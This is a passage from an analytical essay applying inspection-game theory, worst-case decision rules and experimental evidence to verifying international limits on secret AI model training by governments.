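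Once m is above q*, the violation probability is much more like Tsebelis's chance of rain. Cheaper inspections and harsher penalties don't reduce it, because strategic states already comply and committed violators don't respond to either. The inspector needs the best estimate of m it can get, and can't derive one from the payoffs.

This case becomes more likely as the stakes rise. If the inspector's loss from a hidden violation is 5,000 instead of 50, even a 0.1 percent chance of a committed violator exceeds q* and determines the answer. The subjective prior on the kind of state could therefore matter far more than the equilibrium for secret training of a dangerous AI model, where the inspector might fear a very large loss.

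The inspector's best strategy under commitment also depends on m. If the inspector announces an inspection probability p of at least 0.40, strategic states comply and only committed violators remain. Its expected loss is then

50m − p(30m − 1)

If m is below q*, which is 1/30 here, inspecting more than 40 percent of the time costs more than it saves, so the inspector should stay at 40 percent. If m is above q*, each extra inspection saves more than it costs, so the inspector should inspect every time. This rule does not hold when nearly every state would comply without inspections. For example, if there are no committed violators and fewer than 0.8 percent of states are strategic, deterring the strategic states costs more than the damage they would do.

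At m = 1 percent, commitment cuts the inspector's loss from 1.67 to 0.78. At m = 10 percent, the loss is 3.0 with or without commitment, because the inspector would inspect every time anyway. A serious and well-known suspicion of committed violators can therefore make an announced inspection rate credible, since strategic states know that the inspector is not tempted to skip visits.

These results hold only if both sides know m and n. Harsanyi made a similar assumption in the general theory of games in which players don't know each other's characteristics. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes this assumption as requiring players' beliefs to be consistent with each other, as if the players had been drawn at random from populations with known proportions of each type. No such population exists for the few governments that could train a frontier model.

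Suppose the inspector thinks m is 10 percent and n is 20 percent, but the state wrongly believes that the inspector trusts it too much to inspect. A strategic state then violates, so the true chance of a violation is 80 percent instead of 10. The inspector would therefore benefit from making its suspicion known.

### Uncertain payoffs and a smoother response

Dividing states into three kinds is a rough way to describe uncertainty about payoffs. In the running example, constant inspection deters any state that gains less than 21 from a hidden violation, so a state that gains more behaves like a committed violator. A state that would lose by violating even if nobody noticed behaves like an unconditional complier. An inspector can replace the three kinds with a prior over all possible gains.

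If the inspector announces an inspection probability p, the state violates when its gain exceeds

psb/(1 − ps)

The violation probability is the chance that the gain is above this cutoff. Banks and colleagues use a general form of this approach, in which the probability of an attack depends on a defence that the attacker can see. They show that adversarial risk analysis and Harsanyi's equilibrium lead to the same decision in this case, although the two may differ when both sides move at once.

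Suppose the gain still averages 3 but can be much larger, with probability e^(−x/3) of exceeding any amount x. With b = 7 and s = 0.75, the violation probability then falls smoothly as inspections increase.

| Announced p | Gain above which the state violates | Violation probability | Inspector's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.2 | 66% | 29.3 |
| 0.40 | 3.0 | 37% | 14.4 |
| 0.60 | 5.7 | 15% | 5.3 |
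| 0.80 | 10.5 | 3.0% | 1.6 |
| 1.00 | 21.0 | 0.1% | 1.0 |

When the inspector knew the gain was exactly 3, raising p from 0.39 to 0.41 turned certain violation into certain compliance. Here the same change lowers the violation probability only from about 38 to 36 percent. The best p to announce is about 0.97, which gives a loss of 1.01. An inspector who planned for the average gain would announce a little over 0.40 and lose about 14.

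Harsanyi's 1973 argument about private differences in payoffs, which economists call purification, connects the smooth curve to the jump. As the range of possible gains narrows around 3, the curve steepens until a tiny change in p around 0.40 moves the violation probability from 1 to 0.

Without commitment, uncertainty about the state's gain almost doubles the inspection rate but doesn't change the probability of a violation. The inspector is still indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting only when that probability is 1/30. To keep it there, the inspector must inspect 79 percent of the time, so that only a state that gains more than 10.2 will violate.

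### Refusing an inspection with nothing to hide

*Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) considers a state that might welcome punishment, whereas the state in all the models above would rather avoid it. The state may secretly build a bomb, and a stronger rival can attack to destroy it. A state without a bomb can prove this by opening its facilities. If the state refuses to open them, the rival must rely on intelligence that is right with a known probability.

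Both kinds of state in the model would most like to have a bomb and not be attacked. If they have no bomb, a deterrer still prefers not to be attacked, but a provocateur prefers to be, because an unjustified attack would rally support at home and abroad and discredit the rival.

A state known to be a deterrer opens its facilities, and the rival does not attack. A known provocateur never opens its facilities, so the two sides play a game much like the alarm model. In one numerical example, raising the accuracy of the intelligence from 80 to 90 percent lowers the chance of an attack on a provocateur without a bomb from 13.6 to 9 percent. Solving the example further shows that the provocateur's chance of building a bomb falls from 73 to 7 percent. The probability of a bomb after a positive signal also falls, from 91 to 40 percent, the effect O'Neill described.

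When the rival doesn't know which kind of state it faces, it may attack even after its intelligence has correctly found no bomb. This can happen with the example's payoffs and 90 percent accuracy if 10 percent of states are provocateurs and deterrers value being left alone without a bomb at only 0.05, on a scale where an undisturbed bomb is worth 1. In equilibrium, 60 percent of states are deterrers that build a bomb, 30 percent are deterrers that open their facilities, and 10 percent are provocateurs that refuse inspection and have no bomb.

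A refusal raises the probability of a bomb from 60 to 86 percent, because it rules out the states that open up. A reassuring signal then lowers that probability to 40 percent. At 40 percent the rival does equally well by attacking or holding back, and it attacks half the time. Its break-even point is below 50 percent because it loses less by attacking an innocent state than by leaving a bomb in place. A provocateur has a 45 percent chance of being correctly cleared by the intelligence and attacked anyway.

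The result depends on provocateurs being fairly rare. If the rival thinks they are common, it stops attacking after a reassuring signal, even though the state has refused inspection. Deterrers then take advantage of the rival's caution and always build a bomb.

Jelnov and colleagues suggest that Saddam Hussein may have been a provocateur, since Iraq had no forbidden weapons but failed to cooperate fully even when an attack was imminent. I find this unconvincing because their model assumes that an attack would destroy weapons facilities and leave the government in place, while the 2003 invasion was plainly going to overthrow it. They also discuss a model by Baliga and Sjöström in which a weak state refuses inspection because uncertainty about its weapons deters an attack. That motive would fit Iraq better if Saddam was worried about enemies other than the United States.

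A state could refuse an AI inspection for more ordinary reasons, such as protecting commercial secrets or permitted military work at the same data centre. Suppose 90 percent of violators and 30 percent of compliers would refuse. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a 10 percent prior probability of violation to 25 percent. If a less intrusive inspection method cut refusals by compliers to 5 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 18, and a refusal would raise the same prior to 67 percent.

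## Worst-case rules when no single prior can be defended

Suppose a government's analysts give estimates from 0 to 20 percent for the probability that a rival is training a forbidden model. None can persuade the others, and nobody knows the rival's payoffs well enough to calculate a better figure. The government could average the estimates, but nobody could defend the average either. In a 1950 book, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a way to choose without a prior, which is to judge each action by its worst possible outcome.

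### Loss and regret

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) defines the two main worst-case rules. Minimax loss picks the strategy with the lowest worst-case loss, which is why it led the inspector to inspect every time in the running example. Minimax regret picks the strategy with the lowest worst-case regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best the inspector could have done if it had known the truth.

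Letting the inspector randomize doesn't change the answer under minimax loss. If it inspects with probability p, it expects to lose p when the state complies and 50 − 29p when it violates. Violation is the worse case for every value of p, so the inspector plans only for violation.

Regret gives a different picture, because it leaves out the damage that the inspector could not have prevented.

| Regret | State complies | State violates |
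|---|---|---|
| Inspector does not inspect | 0 | 29 |
| Inspector inspects | 1 | 0 |

The inspector loses 50 if it fails to inspect a violator and 21 if it inspects one, so the regret from not inspecting is 29. The regret from inspecting a complier is 1. If the inspector inspects with probability p, its expected regret is p against a complier and 29(1 − p) against a violator. The larger of the two is minimized when they are equal, at p = 29/30, or about 0.97.

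The maximum regret is then also 29/30. A formula in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the same answer by dividing the product of the two actions' largest regrets by their sum, here (29 × 1)/(29 + 1). The paper also shows that a planner who doesn't know which of two options is better always randomizes under minimax regret. An inspector who couldn't randomize would inspect every time and accept a maximum regret of 1.

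The two rules hardly differ when inspections are cheap, but they diverge if an inspection costs 25 instead of 1. Under minimax loss, the inspector still inspects every time because this reduces the worst expected loss from 50 to 45, even though it wastes 25 whenever the state complies. Under minimax regret, the inspector inspects one time in six, because the regret is 5 for not inspecting a violator and 25 for inspecting a complier.

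### The least favourable prior

Worst-case rules don't require the inspector to specify a prior, but they usually imply one, called the least favourable prior. It is the violation probability q that maximizes the inspector's expected loss when the inspector responds optimally to q. If the inspector uses regret instead of loss, the least favourable prior maximizes expected regret.

The central theorem grew out of John von Neumann's work on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Wald applied it to statistics, and David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick gave it a standard textbook treatment in 1954. As stated in MIT's *Minimax Procedures*, it covers problems with a finite number of possible situations and actions. In the running example, it means that

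max over q of (min over p of expected loss) = min over p of (max over q of expected loss)

The inspector's minimax strategy is also a best response to the least favourable prior, provided both the inspector and Nature can randomize. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) states this condition explicitly. Without randomizing, the lowest worst-case regret the inspector can guarantee is 1, but the highest regret Nature can force by choosing a prior first is 29/30, so minimax and maximin regret differ. With infinitely many situations, the usual textbook versions of the theorem also require the loss to vary continuously and the set of situations to be compact (roughly, bounded and including its own limits).

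In the example, the least favourable prior for minimax loss is a 100 percent probability of cheating. At that prior, the inspector's best response has an expected loss of 21, more than at any other prior. So an inspector who follows minimax loss makes the same choice as a Bayesian who is certain that the state is cheating.

For minimax regret, the expected regret is 29q from skipping the inspection and 1 − q from inspecting. The smaller of the two is highest when they are equal, at q = 1/30, which is also the equilibrium violation probability q*.

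To turn losses into regrets, the inspector subtracts the same amount from both options' losses in each situation. This doesn't change which option is better at a given prior, so the break-even point stays at 1/30. Nature also chooses 1/30, because knowing the truth would help the inspector most there. It would reduce the inspector's average loss by 0.97, and by less at any other prior.

### The same prior with a different inspection rate

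The inspector inspects 97 percent of the time under minimax regret and 40 percent of the time in equilibrium, although the prior is the same. In each calculation, the inspector's indifference determines q and the opponent's indifference determines p. The inspector's payoffs are the same in both, so q is the same, but the opponents' payoffs differ. Under minimax regret, the opponent is Nature, which "gains" 29 from an uninspected violation and 1 from a wasted inspection, so it is indifferent at p = 29/30. In equilibrium, the opponent is the real state, which gains 3 from an uninspected violation, expects to lose 4.5 from an inspected one, and gains nothing from a wasted inspection, so it is indifferent at p = 0.4.

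In the notation of the example, the inspection probability under minimax regret is

p = 1 − c/(s(L − l)) = 1 − q*

The regret rule hedges against the inspector's ignorance, and the inspection probability it gives depends only on the inspector's payoffs and the detection probability. The equilibrium inspection probability, g/(s(g + b)), depends on the state's payoffs rather than the inspector's, because it must make the state indifferent between its two actions.

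The most serious problem with using minimax regret to set inspection rates seems to be that it ignores how the state responds to incentives. If an inspection costs more than 18, an inspector who follows minimax regret inspects less than 40 percent of the time, which is too little to deter a violation. At a cost of 25, the inspector inspects one time in six, the state violates for certain, and the inspector expects to lose about 49. Announcing an inspection rate just above 40 percent would have deterred the violation and reduced the expected loss to about 10. This is a version of Tsebelis's Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because the inspector treats a strategic opponent as if it did not react to the inspection rate.

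### When the worst case is the equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, minimax loss and equilibrium lead to the same strategy. In Dresher's two-stage game, for example, the inspector's equilibrium strategy keeps the violator's average gain to at most 1/3, whatever the violator does.

The running example would become zero-sum if the state cared only about maximizing the inspector's loss. The state would then violate every time, because a violation causes the inspector a larger loss than compliance does, with or without an inspection. The inspector would always inspect, as under minimax loss.

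Arms control is rarely zero-sum. In the example, both sides prefer uninspected compliance, which gives each of them 0, to an inspected violation, which gives the inspector −21 and the state −4.5. In a zero-sum game, the two players can't both prefer one outcome to another. Avenhaus and colleagues describe the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour, and *Timely inspection and deterrence* treats deterrence as the usual main purpose of verification. An inspector who uses minimax loss can't give any weight to deterrence, because they assume that the state will violate however likely detection is.

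Constant inspection may deter the state anyway, if the state knows about it. An inspector who follows a worst-case rule does not reconsider whether the next visit is worthwhile, so the rule can work as a commitment. But it requires more inspection than deterrence needs, since a promise to inspect 41 percent of the time would be enough.

### A range of priors

The analysts in the opening example disagree, but none of them thinks the rival is certain to be cheating. The statistician Herbert Robbins proposed a method for such cases in 1951, known as gamma-minimax after the Greek letter that stands for the set of priors under consideration. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) places it between Bayesian methods, which aim to do well on average, and minimax, which guards against bad outcomes "however unlikely". *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) explains that the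 rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian choice when the set contains one prior and to minimax loss when it contains every possible prior.

For a given prior q, the inspector's expected loss is

50q + p(1 − 30q)

The expected loss rises with q for every inspection rate, so with priors from 0 to 20 percent the worst prior is always 20 percent. At that prior the expected loss is 10 − 5p, so the inspector should inspect every time, for a loss of 5. The other analysts' lower estimates have no effect on this result.

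The answer under regret depends on what the inspector compares itself with. Lim and Park's definition uses an inspector who knows whether the state is violating. The expected regret is then p + q(29 − 30p), where p is the probability of inspecting and q is the probability of a violation. Inspecting with probability 29/30 makes the second term zero, so q no longer affects the regret. This is the best choice for any range of q that includes values both above and below 1/30, so it stays the same when the range narrows from 0–100 percent to 0–20 percent.

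But the analysts disagree about the chance of a violation, and none of them would claim to know what the state will do. A more natural comparison is with an inspector who knows only the true chance. If that chance is 0, this inspector never inspects, so the regret is p. If it is 20 percent, this inspector always inspects, and each skipped inspection adds 5 to the expected loss, so the regret is 5(1 − p). The two regrets are equal when p = 5/6, or about 0.83.

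| Range of priors | Inspection rate, gamma-minimax loss | Inspection rate, regret against knowing the truth | Inspection rate, regret against knowing the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0–4% | 100% | 97% | 17% |
| 0–10% | 100% | 97% | 67% |
| 0–20% | 100% | 97% | 83% |
| 0–100% | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The rules therefore respond very differently to changes in the chosen range. Under gamma-minimax loss, raising the top of the range from 3 to 4 percent switches the inspector from never inspecting to always inspecting, so an official who wanted either result could get it by adding or dropping one analyst. The rule that compares the inspector with one who knows the true chance responds much more smoothly.

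The first row also has a problem that no choice of rule can fix. As with a single low prior, the inspector never inspects, so a strategic state violates and every prior in the range is wrong. The inspector can avoid this by using a range for a probability that doesn't depend on inspections, such as the probability that the state is a committed violator. An inspector who can commit to an inspection rate in advance then plans for the top of that range, inspecting just over 40 percent of the time if the top is 3 percent and every time if it is 20 percent.

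### Maxmin expected utility

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, published 1989) gave the best-known justification for using a set of priors. It begins with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 balls, each black or red, but nobody tells the subject how many of each. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100.

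Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability can explain this, because someone who is indifferent between the colours in urn B must give each a 50 percent chance, which would make urn B as attractive as urn A. A set of priors explains the preference if people value each bet at its lowest expected payoff. For a person who thinks the share of black balls in urn B could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, a bet on urn B is then worth $30 and a bet on urn A is worth $50.

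Gilboa and Schmeidler put conditions on a person's preferences. Most of them are familiar from ordinary expected utility theory, such as being able to rank any two options and ranking them consistently. The less familiar ones are these:

- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the person prefers.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

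Urn B shows why a mixture might be better. Tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on gives a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so this bet is worth $50, while a bet on either colour alone is worth $30.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person who meets the conditions chooses as if they had a utility function and a set of priors, and ranked each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. Conversely, anyone who chooses this way meets the conditions. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, only one closed, convex set of priors fits their choices. For a single violation probability, such a set is an interval that includes its endpoints. An inspector whose utility is the negative of its loss and whose priors range from 0 to 20 percent inspects every time, as under gamma-minimax loss.

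In gamma-minimax an analyst supplies the range of priors, while in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem the range describes how someone chooses. So the theorem shows that a cautious inspector can be consistent, but not that the spread of an intelligence agency's estimates is the right range to use. It also gives an inspector who isn't averse to uncertainty no reason to become so.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers a partial reply. It calls a choice objectively rational if every prior in the set supports it. If the analysts' estimates ran from 5 to 20 percent, all of them would favour inspecting and nobody would need a worst-case rule. If the estimates ran from 0 to 20 percent, the analysts would disagree, and the choice would then depend on each option's lowest expected utility across the priors. That ranking is subjective, so others need not share it. This limits pessimism to cases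 the evidence doesn't settle, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with averaging the priors in those cases instead.

### Changing course after an alarm

Worst-case rules become harder to follow once the inspector has evidence. One example is an inspector with the free sensor from the alarm model, which catches 90 percent of violators and gives false alarms for 5 percent of compliant states. Acting against a violator cuts the inspector's loss from 50 to 10, and acting against a compliant state gives it a loss of 160.

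Under minimax regret, the least favourable prior is 18 percent, which is again the equilibrium violation probability. But the inspector acts on 91 percent of alarms, compared with 34 percent in equilibrium.

Minimax loss gives a stranger rule, under which the inspector acts on every alarm and also about 4 percent of the time when the sensor is silent. If the inspector acted only on alarms, its expected loss would be 14 when the state violates and 8 when it complies. Acting occasionally without an alarm lowers the first loss and raises the second until both are about 13.8. This rule is a best response to a 97 percent prior probability of violation, at which the probability is still 80 percent after the sensor stays silent.

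It is hard to imagine a minister ending an agreement because a sensor has detected nothing. For such cases, Lim and Park suggest updating the least favourable prior on the evidence and asking whether acting on the result would be reasonable. They stress that this prior need not be anybody's belief, since it changes with the decision and the options available. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't make an accusation of cheating easier to justify.

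With a range of priors, an inspector who follows the same rule before and after an alarm can reach different decisions. If the priors run from 0 to 20 percent, an inspector who uses gamma-minimax loss plans in advance to act on every alarm. After an alarm, updating each prior turns the range into 0 to 82 percent, and under the same rule the inspector should now act with a probability of only 25 percent. Before the alarm, the worst prior was 20 percent, because violations do so much damage. After it, the inspector must also consider the prior of 0, under which acting would certainly be a mistake, with a loss of 160.

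*Partially Identified Ambiguity* finds that this kind of conflict is common with sets of priors, but a Bayesian with a single prior never faces it. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) relates the difference between planning in advance and choosing afterwards to the timing of an imaginary game against Nature.

For an inspector, the conflict weakens deterrence. If the inspector acts on every alarm, a violator faces a 90 percent chance of punishment. If it acts on only a quarter of them, that chance drops to less than 23 percent, well below the 30 percent needed to deter a violation. A state that expects the inspector to reconsider will therefore violate, even though the announced plan would have deterred it.

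### Worst-case thinking in AI verification

Critics most often object that worst-case rules are too cautious. Wald, quoted by Gilboa and Schmeidler, defended them by saying that a minimax solution seems reasonable when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". This is persuasive if the inspector knows nothing about the chance of cheating, but analysts who disagree about whether it is 2 or 20 percent know quite a lot. They can at least agree that it isn't 100 percent, the prior that minimax loss implies in the running example.

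In *Trust, but P(verify)* (September 2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon tell designers of AI verification that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. They accept that governments can't set worst cases aside altogether, and that doing so becomes harder as the stakes rise. Fear of a Soviet first strike, for example, never really left American planning. For AI, they think the main fears are that a superintelligence escapes control and that a rival crosses an important threshold first.

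Worst-case reasoning can defeat verification when an inspector updates a range of priors. Suppose each inspection independently has a 0.75 probability of finding an existing violation. If the range starts at 0 to 20 percent, two clean inspections lower its top to about 1.5 percent, below the break-even point. If it starts at 0 to 99 percent, six clean inspections are enough. But if the range includes 100 percent, the top never moves, because someone who is certain of a violation will conclude that every clean inspection missed it. Lim and Park likewise point out that an inspector who starts with the set of all priors and updates each one separately learns nothing. Inspections can therefore reassure a government only if it excludes certainty of a violation from its range before they begin.

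Another objection is that the answer depends on which scenarios someone thinks to list. Suppose an official points out that the state might hide its programme so well that no inspection could find it, with the damage still at 50. The inspector then loses 50 without an inspection and 51 with one. This is now the worst case whether or not the inspector inspects, so under minimax loss the inspector should never inspect, whereas without this scenario the inspector should always inspect.

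Minimax regret does much better than minimax loss here. The inspector could have done nothing about the hidden programme, so its only regret is the 1 unit it loses by inspecting, the same as against a complying state. An inspector who minimises maximum regret therefore still inspects 97 percent of the time. This is a good reason to prefer regret to loss when the inspector can do nothing about some violations, as may well be the case with secret AI training.

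Daley describes worst-case reasoning in the politics of the nuclear test ban. A country could muffle the seismic signal of a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, but how well this hid the test depended on geology, construction and whether other signs would give it away. Opponents of a ban emphasized the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Daley expects similar arguments over limits on AI training, where an opponent can present every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement is unverifiable. The inspected country may reason the same way about spying, and judge each request for access by the most that a rival could learn from the data.

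An agreement can limit these arguments by specifying in advance which violations inspectors must be able to catch. As Panda and McKeon explain, the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for timely detection when a country diverts significant quantities of nuclear material from civilian use, but doesn't promise to notice every smaller loss. Daley proposes testing AI verification against threat models agreed beforehand, with independent replication and stated margins of uncertainty. The parties would have to decide how large a secret training run the system must detect, with what probability and how quickly. A state could still cheat in a way nobody had listed, but critics would find it harder to invent a new worst case each time the two sides neared agreement.

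## Evidence from experiments and policing

In the equilibrium of the inspection game, a harsher penalty reduces inspections and leaves the violation rate unchanged, while a higher inspection cost raises the violation rate and leaves inspections unchanged. Laboratories are well suited to testing these predictions because the experimenter sets every payoff and sees every violation, including those that no inspector finds. In experiments, violations respond to the inspector's payoffs much as the theory predicts, but they also respond to penalties, contrary to the equilibrium prediction.

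### Theft and punishment in Leipzig

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, introduced an experiment to test the claim about penalties. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, analysed what appear to be the same data. The subjects were 196 students in Leipzig. Half were potential thieves and half were inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 periods. In each period a computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. The potential thieves could steal from each other, and each inspector watched one of them.

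A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it found a theft. A caught thief paid 6 points in one half of the experiment and 25 in the other, and about half the subjects faced the higher penalty first. In equilibrium, the theft rate is the inspection cost divided by the reward, or 50 percent under both penalties. The inspection rate is the thief's gain divided by the penalty, so it should fall from 83 percent to 20 percent as the penalty rises. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the 15 period averages.

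| Penalty | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 6, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| 25, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| 25, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |

In slides for a 2006 talk, Rauhut estimated that the higher penalty cut theft by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15. Tsebelis had argued that inspections would fall, but the drop was much smaller than the predicted 63 points. In equilibrium, the higher penalty should not have reduced theft.

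Neither inspectors nor potential thieves took full advantage of the other's mistakes. Under the low penalty, inspections were so rare that thieves gained between 1 and 2 points per theft on average, yet potential thieves chose not to steal about a third of the time. Under the high penalty, thieves lost at least 2.75 points per theft on average, but potential thieves still stole in more than a third of cases.

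Earlier replies to Tsebelis showed that penalties can deter rational players if the inspector keeps the fine or can vary its effort. Neither condition held in the Leipzig experiment, where the inspector's reward was fixed and an inspection was all or nothing. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfectly rational. They simulated players who learn from experience and found that, without random errors, theft and inspection rates oscillated around the equilibrium and matched it on average. This partly answers whether the adjustments Tsebelis described would lead to the equilibrium. When decisions were about half calculation and half random error, the simulated rates resembled the students'.

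The fit depends on the kind of noise, as they acknowledge, and noise isn't the only possible explanation. A theft destroyed 5 points of wealth, so some students may have refused to steal on principle. *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis* shows how much such motives can matter. Hörisch and Strassmair (2008) fixed the chance of detection themselves, so subjects had no inspector to outguess. Subjects who faced stronger deterrents stole more, except when the deterrents were very strong. Deterrents reduced stealing among selfish subjects but increased it among fair-minded ones.

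### Changing what the inspector gains or pays

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports a later experiment with 200 subjects, which kept the thief's payoffs fixed and changed the inspector's. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as the equilibrium predicts. They also increased inspections, whereas the equilibrium predicts no change. The experiment therefore showed that a player's payoffs influence both the opponent's behaviour, which Rauhut calls the strategic incentive effect, and the player's own behaviour, which he calls the own incentive effect.

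Dorris and Glimcher (2004) ran a finer test in *Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex is Correlated with the Relative Subjective Desirability*. In their version of the game, an employee chose to work or shirk. The employee always received half a unit of reward for working. For shirking, the employee received 1 unit if the employer did not inspect and nothing if the employer did. A unit was 5 cents for a person and a quarter of a millilitre of water for a thirsty monkey, which chose by looking at one of two targets.

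Only the employer's inspection cost changed between blocks, ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2. With these payoffs, the equilibrium shirking rate equals the inspection cost, so it should rise from 10 to 90 percent as the cost rises, even though the employee's payoffs stay the same. The equilibrium inspection rate is 50 percent in every block.

Five people played against human employers, and eight people and two monkeys played against a computer that learned from their past choices. In every group, shirking rose with the employer's inspection cost. People and monkeys both shirked more than predicted when inspections cost 0.1 or 0.3, and monkeys shirked less than predicted at 0.7 and 0.9. Dorris and Glimcher suggest that the extra shirking at low costs arose partly because employees had to shirk to find out whether the employer was inspecting.

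This is the best laboratory evidence that violations follow the inspector's costs. It is also evidence about learning, because the experimenters did not show people the payoff table and told them only to make as much money as possible. People had 150 trials at each cost, and the main analysis used only the second half of each block. A monkey shirks more when shirking has recently been rewarded, presumably without working out its employer's indifference condition, and the computer's responses bring the shirking rate towards the equilibrium.

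The choices were also fairly unpredictable. At a cost of 0.5, where the best plan is to shirk at random half the time, the previous choice helped predict the next for 3 of the 8 people and in 6 of 47 blocks played by monkeys. So people and monkeys can come close to playing a mixed strategy over many turns.

*Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested a stranger implication, that in an inspection game with transfers between the two sides, fining violators reduces violations but paying a bonus to people found complying on inspection increases violations. The inspector pays the bonus, so inspections become more expensive. In the running example, a bonus of 1 would roughly double the cost of inspecting a state that is probably complying, and the equilibrium violation probability would rise from 3.3 to 6.5 percent.

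In the experiment, fines deterred violations, while bonuses did less harm than predicted. The result for fines can't distinguish between the competing explanations, because equilibrium theory also predicts that a fine deters violations if the inspector keeps it. The result for bonuses is more informative because a bonus makes compliance more attractive to the person who might receive it. If people respond to their own payoffs as well as the inspector's, that attraction partly offsets the predicted harm.

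### Errors that become rarer as they become costlier

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995 to account for such patterns. Players make mistakes, but they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and each player's choices respond to the other's actual, error-prone behaviour. In the common logit version with two options,

probability of violating = 1/(1 + e^(−λd))

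Here d is the expected payoff from violating minus the expected payoff from complying. The precision λ measures how sensitive a player is to that difference. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), a player with λ = 0 picks each option equally often, and as λ grows without bound the player always picks the better one.

Unlike in an ordinary mixed equilibrium, violating and complying have different expected payoffs here. A player who makes errors violates rarely only if violating has the lower expected payoff. Doubling the penalty widens the gap between the two payoffs. The inspector then inspects less, which narrows the gap, but not to its original size. The table applies this to the running example, with λ = 1 for both sides as an illustration.

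| Change to the example | Violation, Nash | Inspection, Nash | Violation, quantal response | Inspection, quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 40% | 6.9% | 75% |
| Penalty b doubled to 14 | 3.3% | 24% | 3.3% | 50% |
| State's gain g doubled to 6 | 3.3% | 62% | 9.1% | 85% |
| Inspection cost c halved to 0.5 | 1.7% | 40% | 5.7% | 77% |
| Loss L from a hidden violation raised to 5,000 | 0.03% | 40% | 1.1% | 100% |

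Both sides' payoffs now affect both probabilities, as in Leipzig. If the state's gain doubles, the chance of a violation rises from 6.9 to 9.1 percent, so an analyst who learns of this should raise their estimate slightly. An analyst who didn't account for the resulting increase in inspections would expect about 22 percent.

The last row matters most for dangerous technologies. Because of errors, the violation probability never falls below 1.1 percent, however much the inspector stands to lose. This state violates at that rate even when it is certain to be inspected. With L at 5,000, the inspector's expected loss is about 15, compared with 1.3 in the Nash equilibrium. A government might make such an "error" because it misjudges the inspectors' abilities or because a faction starts a project without approval.

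Quantal response also describes the Leipzig results better than Nash equilibrium does, though the fit is not close. With λ = 0.2 per point for both roles, the predicted theft rate falls from 59 to 28 percent as the penalty rises, and the predicted inspection rate falls from 54 to 39 percent. The predicted inspection rates are near the students' actual rates, but the predicted drop in theft is steeper than the one observed.

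Researchers disagree about quantal response. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) quotes a 2004 judgement that it "almost always explains the deviations from Nash" and should replace Nash equilibrium as the benchmark. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) points to a failure of the method in matching pennies, a game with the same circular structure as an inspection game. The data come from Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt's *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), in which subjects played each game only once.

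When the payoffs were symmetric, 48 percent of the players in one role chose the first option, close to the equilibrium rate of 50 percent. Goeree and Holt then raised one of that role's payoffs for the first option from 80 cents to $3.20. The equilibrium rate stayed at 50 percent, but 96 percent of the players chose that option. When the payoff was instead 44 cents, 8 percent did. A single value of λ fits the opponents' choices in both versions reasonably well but can't reproduce such a large change in the first role's choices.

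An analyst can't safely apply an estimate of λ, the quantal response parameter, from one game to another, least of all from students stealing points in an experiment to a cabinet deciding whether to train AI in secret. For a suspected AI programme, quantal response is useful mainly for showing whether to adjust the equilibrium probability of cheating up or down.

### Searching cars for drugs

Field data on penalties are hard to interpret. Rauhut and Junker list studies that find a deterrent effect and others that find none. The inspection game could explain why harsher sentences sometimes fail to deter crime, but so could offenders' ignorance of the sentences. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to check whether enforcement fell when penalties rose.

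*Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 2001) uses the theory to test whether police are prejudiced. In its model, police search cars to find as much contraband as possible for their effort, and drivers decide whether to carry drugs. If one group of drivers carried more often than another, police would search that group more, and its members would carry less. In equilibrium, a search is equally likely to succeed in every group that police search, provided it takes the same effort in each. If groups differ in how much they gain from carrying drugs, police search them at different rates, but the success rates stay equal. Officers who are prejudiced against a group would search its members even when success is less likely, so a lower success rate for that group would be a sign of bias.

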